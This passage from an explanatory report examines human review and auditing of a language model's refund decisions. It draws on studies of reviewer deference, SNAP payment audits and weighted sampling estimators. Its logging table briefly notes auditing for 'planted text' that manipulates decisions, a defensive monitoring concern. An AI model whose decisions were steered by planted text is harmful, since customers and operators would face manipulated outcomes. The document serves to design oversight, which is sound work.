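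The students averaged 14.1 minutes per case and followed detailed written instructions, so the study can't separate the effect of time pressure from that of a good checklist. Either way, a person who reviews a case may still miss the error.

### Deference to a model's answer

Clerks at a refund desk usually see the model's answer before deciding for themselves. Worledge and colleagues tested a similar arrangement with 66 other law students, who had up to ten minutes per case. In half the reviews, the students used an assistant that recommended an answer on each requirement and quoted the evidence for it.

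Students with the assistant were 5.3 percentage points more accurate on the average requirement than unaided students, and about 26% faster. They rejected 82% of the cases with major defects, compared with 73% for unaided students, and wrongly rejected 9% of the valid cases, compared with 18%. Only 11 cases had major defects, so the difference in how many each group caught is one case. Aided students sometimes accepted bad recommendations on requirements that unaided students had judged correctly, but they caught most of the assistant's mistakes.

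In another experiment, reported in *Confirmation bias* (2025), people answered 55% of questions correctly by themselves and 71% after interacting with a language model. The model alone answered 75% correctly. The estimated probability that people assigned to the model's answer rose from 0.53 to 0.81. Following the model improved their scores because it was right more often than they were, but they would have done better by always accepting its answers.

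Deferring to the model is more dangerous in a review queue, where its answers are more likely to be wrong. A clerk who accepts "service fee" because the model suggested it delays the decision without adding protection.

*Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on courts, cites several studies in which officials often overrode algorithmic recommendations. But overriding a recommendation isn't necessarily an improvement, so an operator can't infer accuracy from how often clerks disagree with the model.

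### What a production study would have to log

State audits of the Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP), which helps low-income households in the United States buy food, are a useful precedent. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (Chohlas-Wood, 2026) describes how they work. Each month, a state draws a random sample of households receiving benefits, and auditors reread their case files, interview them again and collect new information. In the 2024 fiscal year, a payment counted as an error if it was off by more than $56.

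The auditors record which part of the case was wrong and why. A caseworker may have copied wages incorrectly from a pay stub, or a household may not have reported a job. A program could find the copying error by comparing the file with the pay stub, but the file may contain no sign of the unreported job. Chohlas-Wood's results on AI review come from a simulation with assumed detection rates, so the audits are more relevant to a refund desk than the projected savings are.

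Complaints can't replace a random sample. *A Neuro-Symbolic Framework for Accountability in Public-Sector AI* (2025) uses 50 contested decisions from California's version of SNAP, each with the agency's reasons, the claimant's objections and the outcome. Such records are detailed, but people rarely contest a payment they shouldn't have received. The customer with the misread $4 charge probably wouldn't report the error either.

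A refund desk could copy the SNAP audits if it logged enough about each case.

| What to log | What it allows the desk to measure |
|---|---|
| The email and the customer's records at the time | Whether the decision was correct |
| The model's answer and confidence, with the versions of the model, policy and threshold | Whether errors increased after a change |
| The results of both safeguards, even when one has already stopped the case | How often both miss the same error |
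| The clerk's decision, the time taken and whether the clerk saw the model's answer first | Reviewers' accuracy and deference |
| The chance that the case would enter the audit | The total number of errors, estimated from the sample |
| The auditor's finding, the cause of any error and any sign of planted text | Honest errors separately from manipulated decisions |

The audit must include decisions that passed automatically with high confidence, since nobody else will check them. It doesn't have to sample every kind of case equally. Pinterest samples high-risk content more often and then weights the results to correct for this. In its production data, the method found 6 to 11 times as many violations for the same number of labels. For a refund desk, the estimated number of honest errors passed is:

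$$\hat H = \sum_i \frac{y_i}{\pi_i}$$

The sum covers the audited decisions that took effect without review. *y*<sub>*i*</sub> is 1 if decision *i* was an honest error and 0 otherwise, and π<sub>*i*</sub> is the probability that the audit would select it. Suppose auditors check one in ten of the decisions between the loose and strict thresholds and one in 50 of those above the strict one. If they find 11 honest errors in the first group and two in the second, the estimate is 11 × 10 + 2 × 50 = 210. One more error in the second group would add 50, so the desk would need to audit more decisions there to get a reliable figure.

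Auditors make mistakes too, and Dobi and colleagues describe a standard correction. If auditors recognise a share *r* of the wrong decisions and mistakenly reject a share *f* of the correct ones, a measured error rate *E* corresponds to a true rate of:

$$\frac{E-f}{r-f}$$

With *r* at 90% and *f* at 1%, a measured rate of 3% becomes about 2.2%. When errors are rare, *f* matters most, because even a small share of the many correct decisions can outnumber the real mistakes.

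To measure the effect of loosening the threshold, the desk could add the check everywhere and randomly assign cases to the strict or loose threshold during the same weeks. Auditing both groups would show how many more honest errors pass under the loose one. The reviewers also need a comparison. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), a review of AI in hiring, recommends comparing people working alone with people who see a model's prediction, with and without the evidence for it. At the refund desk, that would mean hiding the model's answer from clerks in a random share of the review queue.

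The desk would have to keep auditing after the study ended. Pinterest tests its labelling model on new content to see whether changes in the content have made it less accurate, and reruns an old test set to detect system faults. When the policy changes, its experts relabel the test set under the new version before re-evaluating reviewers and models.
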